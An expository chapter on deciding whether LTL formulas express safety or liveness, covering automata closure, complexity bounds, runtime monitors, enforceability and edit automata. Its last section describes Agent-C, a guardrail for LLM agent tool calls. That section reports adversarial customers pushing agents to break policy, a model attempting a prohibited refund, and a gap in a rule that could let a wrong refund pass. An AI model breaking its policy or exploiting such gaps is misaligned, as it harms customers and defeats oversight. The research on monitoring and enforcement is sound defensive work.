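This is much harder to read than the original. To confirm that a formula has the required form, we also have to check that each ψᵢ is satisfiable and that the αᵢ cover every case, and we can't do this just by looking at the operators. Manna and Pnueli's alternative, F((α₁ → Xψ₁) ∧ … ∧ (αₙ → Xψₙ)), doesn't need the αᵢ to cover every case, but no two of them may be true at the same position. In 1994, Sistla still described characterising liveness in his logic, which has no past operators, as an open problem.

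## Deciding whether a formula expresses safety or liveness

The validity tests based on the normal form Gα can classify any LTL formula, but the past formula α can be extremely long. Using automata avoids writing α out and also shows why liveness is much harder to test than safety.

### The closure of an automaton

Alpern and Schneider gave the basic method in 1987. It takes a Büchi automaton for a property P and changes it in two steps.

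1. Delete every state from which the automaton accepts no trace.
2. Make every remaining state accepting.

The new automaton recognises cl(P), the smallest safety property that contains P. To prove this, suppose first that it accepts a trace σ. Its run on σ uses only states that remain after step 1, so after any prefix σᵢ the run is in a state from which the original automaton accepts some trace β. Then σᵢβ is in P. Since every prefix of σ can be extended to a trace in P, σ is in cl(P).

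Conversely, suppose σ is in cl(P). Each prefix σᵢ has a continuation in P, and an accepting run on that continuation uses only surviving states. Every prefix therefore has a finite run through surviving states, but the runs for different prefixes may differ. Since there are finitely many states, infinitely many of these runs share their first state, infinitely many of those also share their second state, and so on. The shared states form one infinite run on σ. The new automaton accepts σ because all the states on this run are accepting.

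P is a safety property exactly when the new automaton accepts no trace outside P, and a liveness property exactly when the automaton accepts every trace.

Step 1 is slightly stricter than the rule in the 1987 paper, which deletes only the states that have no path to an accepting state. Suppose the initial state has a loop, and its only exit leads to an accepting state that has no transitions. This automaton accepts nothing, but the 1987 rule keeps both states if we count an accepting state as reaching itself. Step 2 would then produce an automaton that accepts the trace that follows the loop forever, although the closure of the empty property is empty.

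We can run the method on three automata from earlier sections. The automaton for p U q has the states *open*, *settled* and *failed*, of which only *settled* is accepting. The one for p W q is the same except that *open* is accepting too. Step 1 deletes *failed* from both. The automaton for G(r → Fg) has the states *idle* and *waiting*, and step 1 keeps both.

| Formula | A trace that the closure adds | A trace that the closure rejects | Result |
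|---|---|---|---|
| p U q | {p}, {p}, {p}, … | ∅, ∅, ∅, … | neither |
| p W q | none | ∅, ∅, ∅, … | safety |
| G(r → Fg) | {r}, ∅, ∅, … | none | liveness |

A trace in the second column proves that the property is not a safety property, and one in the third column proves that it is not a liveness property. Lichtenstein, Pnueli and Zuck had proposed a different definition in 1985, under which p U q counts as a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider objected that p failing before q holds is a "bad thing". In the automaton, this bad thing is the missing transition from *open* on ∅.

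### Shortcuts for deterministic automata

Both tests become simple if the automaton is deterministic and step 1 has already removed the useless states.

- The property is a liveness property exactly when every state has a transition on every letter. A missing transition rejects all continuations of the word that leads to it, because no other run exists.
- The property is a safety property exactly when every cycle contains an accepting state. If some cycle contains none, a trace that goes round it forever is in the closure but not in the property. Conversely, if the closure adds a trace, the run on that trace eventually stays among non-accepting states, and it must repeat one of them.

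An algorithm can check both conditions in time proportional to the size of the automaton. Neither condition works for nondeterministic automata. In the automaton for "only finitely many a's", the accepting state q₁ has no transition on a, yet the property is a liveness property because another run can stay in q₀. Likewise, a cycle of non-accepting states doesn't rule out safety if some other run accepts the same trace.

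The same features of a deterministic automaton determine how one can prove that a program has the property. Alpern and Schneider first attach an invariant to each automaton state, which is a condition on the program's state, and show that it holds whenever the automaton is in that state. The invariants must imply that the automaton always has a transition for the program's next step. The automaton could still reject by staying forever in a reject knot, their term for a group of non-accepting states that can all reach one another. To rule this out, one needs a quantity that decreases with every step inside the knot and cannot decrease forever.

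The closure has no reject knots, so invariants alone are enough to prove a safety property. The automaton for G(r → Fg) has one reject knot, the single state *waiting*, so its proof also needs a quantity that decreases. For an arbiter that serves its clients in a fixed order, the proof can use the number of steps left before the next grant. This result supports the rule of thumb that safety needs invariants and liveness needs a decreasing quantity as well, which had previously rested on experience with proofs.

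The automaton also yields the liveness part of the decomposition theorem. If it is deterministic, we add one accepting state with a loop on every letter and send every missing transition there. For p U q, the missing transition on ∅ from *open* goes to the added state, and the resulting automaton accepts exactly the traces that satisfy F(¬p ∨ q), the weakest liveness part. For a nondeterministic automaton, Alpern and Schneider run the subset construction alongside it and also accept once the set of possible states becomes empty. For total correctness, the deterministic construction separates partial correctness from the requirement that the program terminate if its precondition holds at the start.

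### Testing a formula for safety

Suppose the input is a nondeterministic automaton for P. We can build an automaton for the closure of P, but we must still check whether it accepts a trace outside P. The obvious way is to intersect it with an automaton for the complement of P. Complementing a Büchi automaton with n states by Safra's construction gives 2^O(n log n) states. If the automaton came from a formula of length m, n may already be exponential in m, so the complement may have doubly exponentially many states.

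Complementing a property takes less computation when an LTL formula φ defines it, because ¬φ defines the complement. Negating φ adds only one symbol, so the automaton for ¬φ, like the one for φ, has at most 2^O(m) states. This gives the following test.

1. Build a Büchi automaton for φ and take its closure.
2. Build a Büchi automaton for ¬φ.
3. Run the two automata side by side on the same trace, and accept if both accept.
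4. Report that φ expresses a safety property exactly when the combined automaton accepts no trace.

For p U q, the combined automaton accepts only the trace {p}, {p}, {p}, …, which the closure adds. For p W q, it accepts no traces.

The combined automaton can have exponentially many states, but the algorithm need not store them all. Sistla showed this in 1994 with a single graph that serves both φ and ¬φ. Each node of the graph contains, for every subformula of φ, either that subformula or its negation. The search goes through pairs of nodes that agree on the atomic propositions. One node in the pair follows a trace that violates φ, and the other checks that φ remains achievable. φ fails to express a safety property exactly when the graph has a path of pairs with these features:

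- In the first pair, one node contains ¬φ and the other contains φ.
- The path reaches a cycle on which the ¬φ side fulfils everything it has promised for later.
- On the φ side, the formulas in each node are jointly satisfiable.

For p U q, a single pair of nodes is enough. Both nodes contain p and ¬q, and one also contains ¬(p U q) while the other contains p U q. The pair has an edge to itself. The ¬φ side has no outstanding promises, since ¬(p U q) can hold because q never occurs. The φ side is satisfiable because q can still occur later. Following this cycle forever gives the trace {p}, {p}, {p}, ….

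A node takes one bit per subformula to describe, so its description is short even when the graph is too large to store. The algorithm guesses a path one node at a time, checks each edge using the two nodes it joins, and then discards the earlier node. To recognise a cycle, it stores the node where the cycle began and the promises fulfilled since. A step counter stops the search once it has run long enough to visit every node. Checking that a node is satisfiable is an ordinary LTL satisfiability problem, which can be solved in polynomial space. Savitch's theorem removes the guessing and at most squares the memory used, so the whole test is in PSPACE.

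### Why safety cannot be easier than validity

Sistla also proved that the problem is PSPACE-hard by reducing validity to it. Let φ be any LTL formula and q an atomic proposition that doesn't occur in it. Then φ ∨ Fq expresses a safety property exactly when φ is valid.

If φ is valid, so is φ ∨ Fq, and a valid formula expresses a safety property because no trace violates it. If φ isn't valid, some trace σ violates it. Since φ does not mention q, we can remove q from every letter of σ and the resulting trace still violates φ. It also violates Fq. But every prefix of this trace can be extended with {q}, which makes Fq true, so the trace has no bad prefix and φ ∨ Fq does not express a safety property.

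Deciding whether an LTL formula expresses a safety property is PSPACE-complete. The problem is PSPACE-hard because LTL validity, which is also PSPACE-complete, reduces to it in polynomial time. If the proposition q does not occur in φ, then φ is valid exactly when φ ∨ Fq expresses a safety property.

### Why liveness costs more

To test φ for liveness, we check whether the closure automaton accepts every trace. Sistla's algorithm treats the closure as an automaton on finite words in which every state is accepting, and checks whether this automaton accepts every finite word. A word that the automaton rejects is a bad prefix for φ.

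To be sure that a nondeterministic automaton rejects a word, the algorithm has to follow all the automaton's runs at once. The subset construction does this, but for a formula of length m the automaton may have 2^O(m) states, so recording one set of them takes 2^O(m) bits. The algorithm can search for a rejected word letter by letter and keep only the current set, so deciding liveness is in EXPSPACE. Exploring all the sets takes doubly exponential time.

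An automaton for ¬φ accepts the traces that violate φ, but this is not enough to identify a bad prefix, because every continuation of a bad prefix must violate φ. To show that φ does not express safety, however, it is enough to find one trace that has accepting runs in both the automaton for the closure of φ and the automaton for ¬φ. A search can guess both runs step by step.

This explains why the algorithm uses so much memory, but a better algorithm might exist. A simple reduction from satisfiability shows only that deciding liveness is PSPACE-hard. For a formula φ without past operators, Fφ expresses a liveness property exactly when φ is satisfiable. If some trace satisfies φ, appending it to any finite word gives a trace that satisfies Fφ. If no trace satisfies φ, then Fφ is also unsatisfiable and so does not express liveness. This reduction left a large gap between the PSPACE lower bound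 and the EXPSPACE upper bound.

### The matching lower bound

Two groups independently closed the gap in 2015 by showing that deciding liveness is EXPSPACE-hard. Kupferman and Gal Vardi published one proof in *On Relative and Probabilistic Finite Counterability*, and Diekert, Muscholl and Walukiewicz published the other in *A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata*. According to the second paper, Muscholl and Walukiewicz had found a proof in 2012 but never published it.

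A 1997 paper by Ulrich Nitsche and Pierre Wolper stated that deciding liveness for LTL is PSPACE-complete. In June 2012, Andreas Bauer told Diekert and his co-authors that the published proofs were not convincing and that the problem's complexity should be considered open. Slides by Kupferman and Vardi cite two works from 2014 that also called it open. The 2015 results show that the PSPACE claim was false, since EXPSPACE is known to contain problems outside PSPACE.

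Diekert and colleagues start with a Turing machine M, which uses exponential space, and an input w. They construct an LTL formula that expresses liveness exactly when M does not accept w. The formula's length is polynomial in the length of w.

1. **A finite word can write out a computation.** It lists the contents of M's tape at each step, one step after another. The tape has 2^N cells, where N is polynomial in the length of w, and an N-bit address follows the contents of each cell. The last tape in the list must contain M's accepting state, and the letter # marks the end.
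2. **Other beginnings are harmless.** If a trace does not begin with a list in this format, it satisfies the formula whatever comes later.
3. **The rest of the trace has to report a mistake.** The alphabet contains N extra letters k₁, …, k_N. The formula reads the set of extra letters that occur infinitely often as an address. For N = 3, a trace in which k₁ and k₃ recur forever but k₂ does not gives the address 101, or cell 5. The trace satisfies the formula if the contents of that cell, at some step in the list, do not follow from the previous step by M's rules.

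If M accepts w, some word encodes a correct accepting computation. This word contains no mistake, so every continuation violates the formula and the word is a bad prefix. If M does not accept w, every supposed accepting computation contains a mistake. We can continue the word with the letters that give the mistake's address, so there are no bad prefixes.

The formula is short because it checks only one cell address on each trace. It recognises that address by comparing N bits, requiring the jth bit to be 1 exactly when GFkⱼ holds. Every address is still checked, because a prefix is bad only if all its continuations violate the formula, and these include one for each of the exponentially many addresses.

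Kupferman and Vardi use the same idea with tiles. Their problem is to decide whether a grid 2ⁿ tiles wide can be filled, given the tiles in two of the corners and rules about which tiles may be neighbours. A finite word lists the tiles row by row, and the last occurrence of a marker in the trace selects the column in which the formula checks vertical neighbours. Since the last marker may appear at any address, a word that works for every continuation must obey the rules in every column.

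### What the form of the input changes

Kupferman and Vardi also compare formulas with automata and measure how long the shortest bad prefix can be. The table combines their results with the shortcuts for deterministic automata.

| Input | Deciding safety | Deciding liveness | Shortest bad prefix, if one exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic Büchi automaton with n states | linear time | linear time | at most n letters |
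| Nondeterministic Büchi automaton with n states | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | up to exponential in n |
| LTL formula of length m | PSPACE-complete | EXPSPACE-complete | up to exponential in m for a safety formula, up to doubly exponential otherwise |

The first row doesn't give a faster method for formulas, because a deterministic automaton may be doubly exponentially larger than the formula, and some formulas, such as FGp, have no deterministic Büchi automaton.

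For nondeterministic automata, Diekert and colleagues prove that deciding liveness is PSPACE-hard by reducing from the problem of whether an automaton on finite words accepts every word over its alphabet. They add a new letter b and build a Büchi automaton that accepts a trace if the part before the first b is a word that the original automaton accepts. If the original automaton rejects some word u, then ub is a bad prefix. If the original automaton accepts every word, then any finite word has a continuation that the new automaton accepts.

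Kupferman and Vardi give a family of small nondeterministic automata that have only long bad prefixes. In an example over the alphabet {a, b}, the automaton guesses one of the primes 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 and counts the a's before the first b modulo that prime. It accepts if the number of a's is zero or is not a multiple of the chosen prime, or if no b ever comes. A bad prefix must be rejected for all six primes, so the number of a's before its first b must be a positive multiple of 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 30,030. An automaton for this safety property needs only 43 states, but its shortest bad prefix has 30,031 letters.

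Safety formulas can have long bad prefixes too. Kupferman and Vardi describe the property that a trace does not begin by counting from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1 in binary. For n = 2, the shortest bad prefix is 00#01#10#11#. An LTL formula of length proportional to n can express this property, but for n = 20 the shortest bad prefix has about 22 million letters. Doubly exponential length arises in the liveness lower bound, where a bad prefix may have to contain a whole computation with doubly exponentially many steps.

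Kupferman and Vardi found the difference between the last two rows surprising, because LTL can be exponentially more concise than automata, and one might expect this to make both tests harder for formulas. The safety test stays in the same complexity class, since one can negate the formula instead of complementing an automaton, but the liveness test becomes exponentially harder.

### Bad prefixes for one system, or for almost every continuation

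A liveness property has no bad prefixes, but a particular system may have finite behaviours after which it can no longer satisfy the property. Suppose an arbiter can enter an error state from which it never grants anything. If it does so while a request is waiting, G(r → Fg) is sure to fail, although a different arbiter could still satisfy the formula after the same events. Kupferman and Vardi call such a finite behaviour a bad prefix relative to the system, and define relative versions of safety and liveness by considering only the traces that the system can produce.

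For a finite system, a property P is safety relative to the system exactly when the system's traces that belong to P form an ordinary safety property. The relative tests are in the same complexity classes as the ordinary ones, and their running time grows linearly with the size of the system. Deciding relative safety is at least as hard as checking whether the system satisfies a formula φ. If we duplicate each of the system's states so that a new proposition q can be true or false at every step, then φ ∨ Fq is safety relative to the enlarged system exactly when the original system satisfies φ.

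Under their other variant, a word is bad if a randomly chosen continuation satisfies the property with probability 0. For example, the formula (r ∧ GFg) ∨ (¬r ∧ FG¬g) expresses a liveness property. But if the first letter contains no request, the formula requires grants to stop eventually. A random continuation almost surely contains infinitely many grants, so this one-letter word is already bad. The probabilities of the letters do not matter as long as none is zero.

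For this variant, deciding whether a formula has a bad prefix is PSPACE-complete, so it is exponentially easier than deciding liveness. A property that a Büchi automaton recognises has such a prefix exactly when a random trace satisfies it with probability less than 1, and an algorithm can check this without following every run on a word. The traces that violate the property but have no such prefix have total probability 0.

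This is useful for explaining why a randomly driven system fails, but it does not replace the ordinary test. A malicious client or a deterministic controller that chooses the letters may produce behaviour that has probability 0 under random choice.

### Formulas with deadlines

Plain LTL has to express a deadline of 1,000 steps with a long row of X's. Timed propositional temporal logic (TPTL) can store the time of one event in a variable and compare it with the time of another. In TPTL, "a grant within 1,000 time units of every request" becomes

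G x.(r → F y.(g ∧ y ≤ x + 1000)),

where "x." stores the current time in x. The number takes only four digits to write, but an automaton for the formula may have to count through all the values up to it.

*Deciding safety and liveness in TPTL* (Cotrini Jiménez, Basin and colleagues, 2014) studies both problems for this logic. When times are whole numbers, satisfiability is EXPSPACE-complete for TPTL, compared with PSPACE-complete for LTL. Adding ∨ Fq to a TPTL formula gives another TPTL formula, so Sistla's reduction still works and deciding safety is EXPSPACE-hard. The number of automaton states can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, so describing a state can take exponentially many bits. Searching pairs of states for a failure of safety therefore takes exponential space, and searching sets of states for a bad prefix takes doubly exponential space.

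If times may be arbitrary real numbers, satisfiability and validity for TPTL are both undecidable. By the same reduction, no algorithm can decide whether a TPTL formula expresses a safety property.

### Tools and current uses

These are worst-case bounds, and the formulas people write are usually short. Spot, the library from the previous section, can test where a formula belongs in Manna and Pnueli's hierarchy. Its command-line tool ltlfilt can select the safety formulas from a list, including those that do not look like safety formulas. According to DragonFly BSD's copy of the tool's manual page, this check uses a method published in 2007 by Christian Dax, Jochen Eisinger and Felix Klaedtke and based on the subset construction.

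Spot's documentation also classifies 55 specification patterns that Matthew Dwyer and colleagues collected in 1998. It puts 37 in the safety class, 12 in recurrence, 2 in obligation, 2 in reactivity, and 1 each in guarantee and persistence. These counts suggest that about two thirds of common requirements are safety properties. Unlike many of the random formulas, none of the patterns is both a safety and a guarantee property.

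Liveness is not one of the hierarchy's levels, so Spot has a separate function for testing it. A formula that passes both the safety and liveness tests must be valid, so if some trace violates it, one of the tests gave a wrong result.

Verification tools also use the distinction to decide how to transform a problem. *A Modular Program-Transformation Framework for Reducing Specifications to Reachability* (2025) presents a framework that rewrites a program and its specification so that a tool need only check whether the program can reach an error location. Any safety formula in LTL can be encoded this way, because a bad prefix is a finite path to an error. The framework uses a separate transformation for programs annotated with conditions that must eventually hold. This transformation checks for an execution that visits the same program state twice without meeting all the conditions, since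 the program could repeat the steps in between forever.

The paper argues from the decomposition theorem that handling both safety and liveness formulas leads to handling all of LTL. This requires a method for arbitrary liveness formulas, many of which require more than each of several conditions holding once. For example, G(r → Fg) requires every request to be eventually granted, so a search for a repeated state would have to look for a cycle on which a request stays unanswered. Such a search also finds every violation only if the program has finitely many states. A program that increases a counter forever never repeats a state, even if it never does what the specification requires.

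## Monitoring and stopping an agent at runtime

Deciding whether a formula expresses safety requires only the formula, but checking in advance that a system obeys it also requires a model of the system. For many systems, including agents controlled by large neural networks, nobody has a usable model. The alternative is to use a monitor, which reads each run letter by letter as it happens and reports a verdict as soon as it is certain. Every run that violates a safety formula has a bad prefix, so a monitor that recognises bad prefixes will catch every violation.

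### From a formula to a monitor

To build the monitor, we take a Büchi automaton for the formula, delete every state from which it accepts no trace, and apply the subset construction. The set of states the monitor tracks becomes empty exactly at the first bad prefix, because as long as one state remains, some continuation satisfies the formula.

For G(g → (r ∨ Y *pending*)), the rule that every grant must answer a waiting request, the result has three states.

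| From | on ∅ | on {r} | on {g} | on {r, g} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *clear* (initial) | *clear* | *waiting* | *violated* | *clear* |
| *waiting* | *waiting* | *waiting* | *clear* | *clear* |
| *violated* | *violated* | *violated* | *violated* | *violated* |

On {r}, {g}, {g} the monitor goes to *waiting*, back to *clear* and then to *violated*, so it reports at the third letter.

Other formulas need far larger monitors. In *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, Kupferman and Moshe Vardi (2010; journal version 2001) prove bounds on the size of an automaton that accepts exactly the bad prefixes. For a Büchi automaton with n states, the worst-case size is 2^Θ(n), meaning that the upper and lower bounds are both exponential in n. For a formula of length m, the size is at most 2^(2^O(m)), and some formulas need at least 2^(2^Ω(√m)) states, where Ω marks a lower bound. Allowing the automaton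 to be nondeterministic does not improve these bounds, which they found surprising.

A version of their example shows why. An arbiter serves n numbered clients, and the letter & stands for a reset. The rule requires the letter right after the first reset to be a client not yet served. The run 1, 2, &, 2 breaks the rule, and a nondeterministic automaton can catch such violations with about n states by guessing the repeated client in advance. But if all n clients have already been served, the reset itself completes a bad prefix, because no new client is left. To report the violation at that moment, the automaton must track which clients have appeared, and there are 2ⁿ possible sets. If n-bit numbers replace the client names, a formula of length quadratic in n can express a similar rule, and the number of possible sets rises to 2^(2ⁿ).

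A monitor can keep only the current set of Büchi states, rather than this whole automaton, and compute the next set when a letter arrives. This takes at most 2^O(m) bits. If the designer has written the requirement in Thomas's form Gα, the monitor needs even less memory. One bit for each subformula of α is enough, since φ S ψ is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and φ S ψ was true one step ago. The monitor reports a violation when α becomes false, which, as with G¬Yr, may be later than the first bad prefix.

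Kupferman and Vardi also considered deliberately allowing late reports. They call an automaton fine if it accepts at least one bad prefix of every violating trace, though not necessarily the first. They left open whether every safety formula has a fine automaton of manageable size. Kupferman and Lampert, in *On the Construction of Fine Automata for Safety Properties*, showed that 2^O(m) states are always enough.

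The construction counts visits to accepting states. Let A be a Büchi automaton for the violations, with k accepting states, and let B be an automaton for the formula, with n states and no useless ones. If a run of A on a finite word visits accepting states more than k·n times, the word is a bad prefix. If it weren't, B would also have a run on the word, and the two automata would be in the same pair of states at two of the visits. Repeating the letters between those visits forever would give a trace that A accepts. B would accept it too, because for a safety property every infinite run through useful states belongs to a trace in the property. No trace can both violate and satisfy the formula, so the word must be a bad prefix.

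### Prefixes that show the whole violation

A tool can also evaluate a formula directly on the run so far, without building an automaton. This works when the prefix is what Kupferman and Vardi call informative. To test a prefix for ψ, we write ¬ψ with negations only in front of propositions and attach to each position a set of subformulas that must hold there. The sets have to follow these rules:

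- The first set contains ¬ψ.
- A proposition or negated proposition in a set agrees with the letter at that position.
- A conjunction adds both its parts to the same set, and a disjunction adds at least one.
- Xφ adds φ to the next set.
- φ U χ adds χ to the same set, or else adds φ to the same set and φ U χ to the next.
- φ R χ adds χ to the same set, and also adds either φ to the same set or φ R χ to the next.
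- The set after the last letter is empty, so nothing is left to fulfil.

The prefix is informative if such sets exist. For example, the prefix {p}, ∅ is informative for Gp. The negation of Gp is F¬p, and the sets are {F¬p}, then {F¬p, ¬p}, then the empty set.

The formula G(p ∨ (Xq ∧ X¬q)) is equivalent to Gp, since q cannot be both true and false at the next step. So {p}, ∅ is a bad prefix for it too. But this prefix is not informative. The formula's negation is F(¬p ∧ (X¬q ∨ Xq)), so the set at the position where p fails must contain X¬q or Xq. The next set then contains ¬q or q, so it isn't empty. Any third letter makes one of the two true, so the set after it can be empty. Direct evaluation therefore detects the violation one step after the automaton does.

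The check takes time proportional to the number of letters times the length of the formula. Kupferman and Vardi suggest applying it to both ψ and ¬ψ, which gives the answers "violated", "satisfied" or "undetermined" for any LTL formula. A delay of one step matters if the monitor is supposed to prevent the step at which p fails, but hardly matters if the monitor only writes a log.

For some safety formulas, direct evaluation never finds the violation at all. Kupferman and Vardi's example is

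(G(q ∨ FGp) ∧ G(r ∨ FG¬p)) ∨ Gq ∨ Gr.

This is equivalent to Gq ∨ Gr. Whether FGp holds does not depend on the position, because it concerns only what happens in the long run. So G(q ∨ FGp) is equivalent to Gq ∨ FGp, and G(r ∨ FG¬p) to Gr ∨ FG¬p. For both to hold without Gq or Gr, we would need FGp and FG¬p together, which is impossible. The first disjunct therefore adds nothing to the other two. (The paper's introduction prints GF for FG. That formula does not express safety, because p can be true infinitely often and false infinitely often.)

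A run violates Gq ∨ Gr once q and r have each failed, so the single letter ∅ is a bad prefix. But the negation of the long formula requires F(¬q ∧ GF¬p) or F(¬r ∧ GFp), and each of these puts a formula beginning with G in some set and every later one. The last set is therefore never empty, so no prefix is informative for the long formula.

Kupferman and Vardi call such formulas pathologically safe. A formula is intentionally safe if all its bad prefixes are informative, and accidentally safe if only some are but every violating trace has an informative one. Safety-LTL formulas are never pathologically safe, because their negations use only the temporal operators X and U, which must be satisfied within finitely many steps. Every safety property expressible in LTL can be written in Safety-LTL, so pathological safety always results from how someone wrote the requirement. A designer can check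 whether a formula is pathologically safe, a problem that is PSPACE-complete. If it is not, Kupferman and Lampert's counter will still detect the violation eventually.

### Monitorable properties

Outside the safety class, a monitor may also need to report success. It can do so after a good prefix, which is a finite word whose every continuation satisfies the formula. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart) uses three verdicts: true after a good prefix, false after a bad one, and inconclusive otherwise. We can produce all three by running two subset constructions side by side, one for φ and one for ¬φ. The verdict is false if the set for φ becomes empty and true if the set for ¬φ does.

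A property is monitorable if a verdict always remains possible:

∀u ∈ Σ∗ ∃v ∈ Σ∗: uv is a good prefix or a bad prefix.

According to *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (Bauer, 2010), Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks first formalised monitorability for a formula and a particular finite word. A formula is monitorable in itself if it is monitorable for every finite word. A finite word is called ugly if no continuation of it can lead to a verdict.

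Every safety property is monitorable. If a finite word u can be extended to a bad prefix, that extension gives a verdict. If it cannot, no trace that begins with u has a bad prefix, so all of them satisfy the property and u is already a good prefix. Taking complements gives the same result for co-safety properties.

Monitorable properties are also closed under intersection. We extend a finite word u until one of the two properties has a verdict. If that verdict is false, the intersection is false as well. If it is true, we extend the word further until the other property has a verdict, which is also the verdict for the intersection. Since monitorable properties are closed under complement too, every Boolean combination of safety and co-safety properties is monitorable, which covers the whole obligation class.

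Some monitorable properties are outside that class. Let e mean "an error occurs" and g mean "a grant occurs". The property G¬e ∧ GFg requires that there be no errors and infinitely many grants. It is neither a safety nor a co-safety property, but it is monitorable because an error can follow any finite word and would violate the property. This is of little use in practice, since the monitor in effect checks only G¬e. If the system makes no errors and no grants, it violates the property, but the monitor stays inconclusive forever.

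Diekert and colleagues make this point with an unused letter. Any property over {a, b} becomes monitorable if we add a letter c to the alphabet and count every trace containing c as a violation. The monitor can then always reach a verdict if c appears, but c may never appear. They also prove that if a monitor has n states, some word w of at most (n − 1)² letters forces a verdict, whatever finite word came before it. To build w, we choose letters that take one state to a verdict, find where those letters take the next state, add letters that take it from there to a verdict, and repeat for the remaining states. Once a verdict is reached, later letters don't change it.

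GFp is not monitorable, because we can continue any finite word with {p} forever to satisfy it or with ∅ forever to violate it. No finite word is good or bad, so every finite word is ugly. The same argument works for G(r → Fg), using {g} forever to satisfy it and {r} forever to violate it. Some liveness properties are monitorable, such as Fg, for which a monitor can report success at the first grant. A property may also become unmonitorable only after certain prefixes. In Bauer's example a ∧ X(GFb), the monitor reports a violation immediately if the first letter lacks a, and otherwise it can never reach a verdict.

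Deciding monitorability takes polynomial time for a deterministic Büchi automaton and is PSPACE-complete for a nondeterministic one. Bauer claimed in 2010 that the problem is also PSPACE-complete for LTL formulas, but in 2015 Diekert and colleagues accepted only that it is PSPACE-hard and in EXPSPACE. I would go with the more cautious statement, because Bauer's paper also claims that deciding liveness of an LTL formula is PSPACE-complete, which turned out to be false.

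### What halting can enforce

A monitor with control over the system can stop a run instead of just reporting on it. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) characterised what such a monitor can achieve if it can only watch and halt. Schneider had given the definition of liveness with Alpern fifteen years earlier.

At each step the mechanism has seen only a finite history, and it either lets the run continue or halts it. Let B be the set of histories at which it halts. A run continues undisturbed exactly when none of its prefixes is in B, and the set of all such runs is by definition a safety property. If the mechanism enforces a policy P, it must leave alone every run in P and halt every run outside P. So P is the set of undisturbed runs and is therefore a safety property.

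The argument also excludes policies that compare runs, such as noninterference, because the mechanism observes only the current run. According to the summary by Basin et al. (2012), a policy is enforceable only if the sequence of actions is enough to check it and nothing bad happens on any prefix of a satisfying trace.

Not every safety property can be enforced by halting the agent, because the mechanism must be able to prevent the violating step before it happens. It can block a grant, for example, but it cannot stop a deadline from passing. Similarly, a monitor that detects an unauthorised payment one step late can report the violation but cannot enforce the property.

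### Holding actions back

Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker replied that real mechanisms can do more than halt a program. They described edit automata, which read each action the program attempts and may let it through, suppress it, or insert other actions on the program's behalf. Such a mechanism can enforce some properties that are not safety properties.

Suppose a travel program must eventually pay for every booking, G(b → Fp), where a payment settles all earlier bookings. No finite run violates this, so a mechanism that can only halt the program never has a reason to intervene. An edit automaton can suppress each booking and every action after it, keep these actions in a list, and insert the whole list when the program attempts a payment. If a payment eventually follows every booking, every action eventually takes place in its original order. If the program never pays for its last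 booking, that booking never takes place.

The same method works for any recurrence property GFα, where α is a past formula. The mechanism holds actions back until α is true and then releases them. If α is true infinitely often, it releases every action. If not, it releases actions only up to the last point where α is true, or none if α is never true. GFp can be enforced this way even though it is not monitorable, because a monitor must reach a verdict about the whole infinite run, while the mechanism only has to stop at a point where p is true. Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier (2010) study both monitoring and enforcement in terms of the hierarchy that contains the recurrence class.

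Buffering works only if the program can continue without the results of its suppressed actions. If the program needs a booking number from the airline before it can pay, suppressing the booking will make it wait forever, even though it would have obeyed the rule without intervention. The list of suppressed actions can also grow without limit.

### Rules for the tool calls of language-model agents

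A language-model agent acts by generating tool calls, such as a database query or a refund, which ordinary software then carries out. A program can inspect each call before it runs and block one that would cause a violation, but it can't prevent a missed deadline this way. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind called Agent-C.

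Agent-C's rule language has the predicates Before, After, Forall and Exists, and its rules can mention a call's arguments, its output and the current contents of the database. One rule allows the agent to look up an order only after a successful call to the tool that finds a customer by email. The order must exist and belong to that customer. If d means "look up order k" and a means "the owner of order k has been identified", the temporal core of the rule is G(d → YOa). This is a safety formula in Thomas's form, and a monitor needs one bit per order to check it. The order numbers and database conditions go beyond propositional logic, so Agent-C translates its rules into first-order logic and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that tests whether such formulas can be satisfied.

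Another rule requires refunds to go to the original payment method or to a gift card. This is also a safety rule, and it needs no history apart from what the database records. Agent-C can enforce only safety properties, because it counts an agent as compliant when the list of calls so far satisfies the rules at every step, and a requirement on every prefix always defines a safety property. A rule that a confirmation must follow each refund would therefore fail as soon as the agent made a refund, just as G(r → Fg) became G(r → g) when we required it of every prefix.

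When the model begins a call, Agent-C parses it, queries the database if necessary and checks whether adding the call to the list would break a rule. If so, it makes the model generate again, with a penalty on the rejected choice, until a permitted call appears or the retries run out. With open-weight models, it can redo a single argument or tool name. Providers of closed models do not expose the probabilities of all possible next tokens, so Agent-C has to resample larger parts of the output. These checks and retries add computation before each call, which Agent-C limits by reusing the solver's earlier results.

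Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written policy. They added customers who try to get the agent to break the policy. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund even though its instructions prohibited it. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a person.

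The comparison included two earlier guardrails. DynaGuard uses a second language model to judge the agent's output, and AgentSpec checks the agent's actions against written constraints while the agent runs. Utility in the table is the share of tasks the agent completed without breaking the policy.

| Guardrail | Conformance, average over open-weight models | Utility, Qwen3-32B on retail tasks |
|---|---|---|
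| None | 37.79% | 25.52% |
| DynaGuard | 73.8% | 9.57% |
| AgentSpec | 82.27% | 37.39% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.31% |

The closed models of 2025 broke the rules less often. Without guardrails, conformance was 77.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 83.7% for GPT-5, and Agent-C raised both to 100%. Utility also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5.

The 100% figures are less impressive than they look, because a system that blocks every call that breaks a rule will conform to its rules by construction. The gain in utility is better evidence, since blocking calls could easily have made the agents less useful. The rules may also differ from the written policy. The policy allows refunds to "an existing gift card", but the condition that Kamath and colleagues print checks only that the payment method's name contains "gift_card". Unless the refund tool makes its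 own check, a refund to someone else's gift card would pass.

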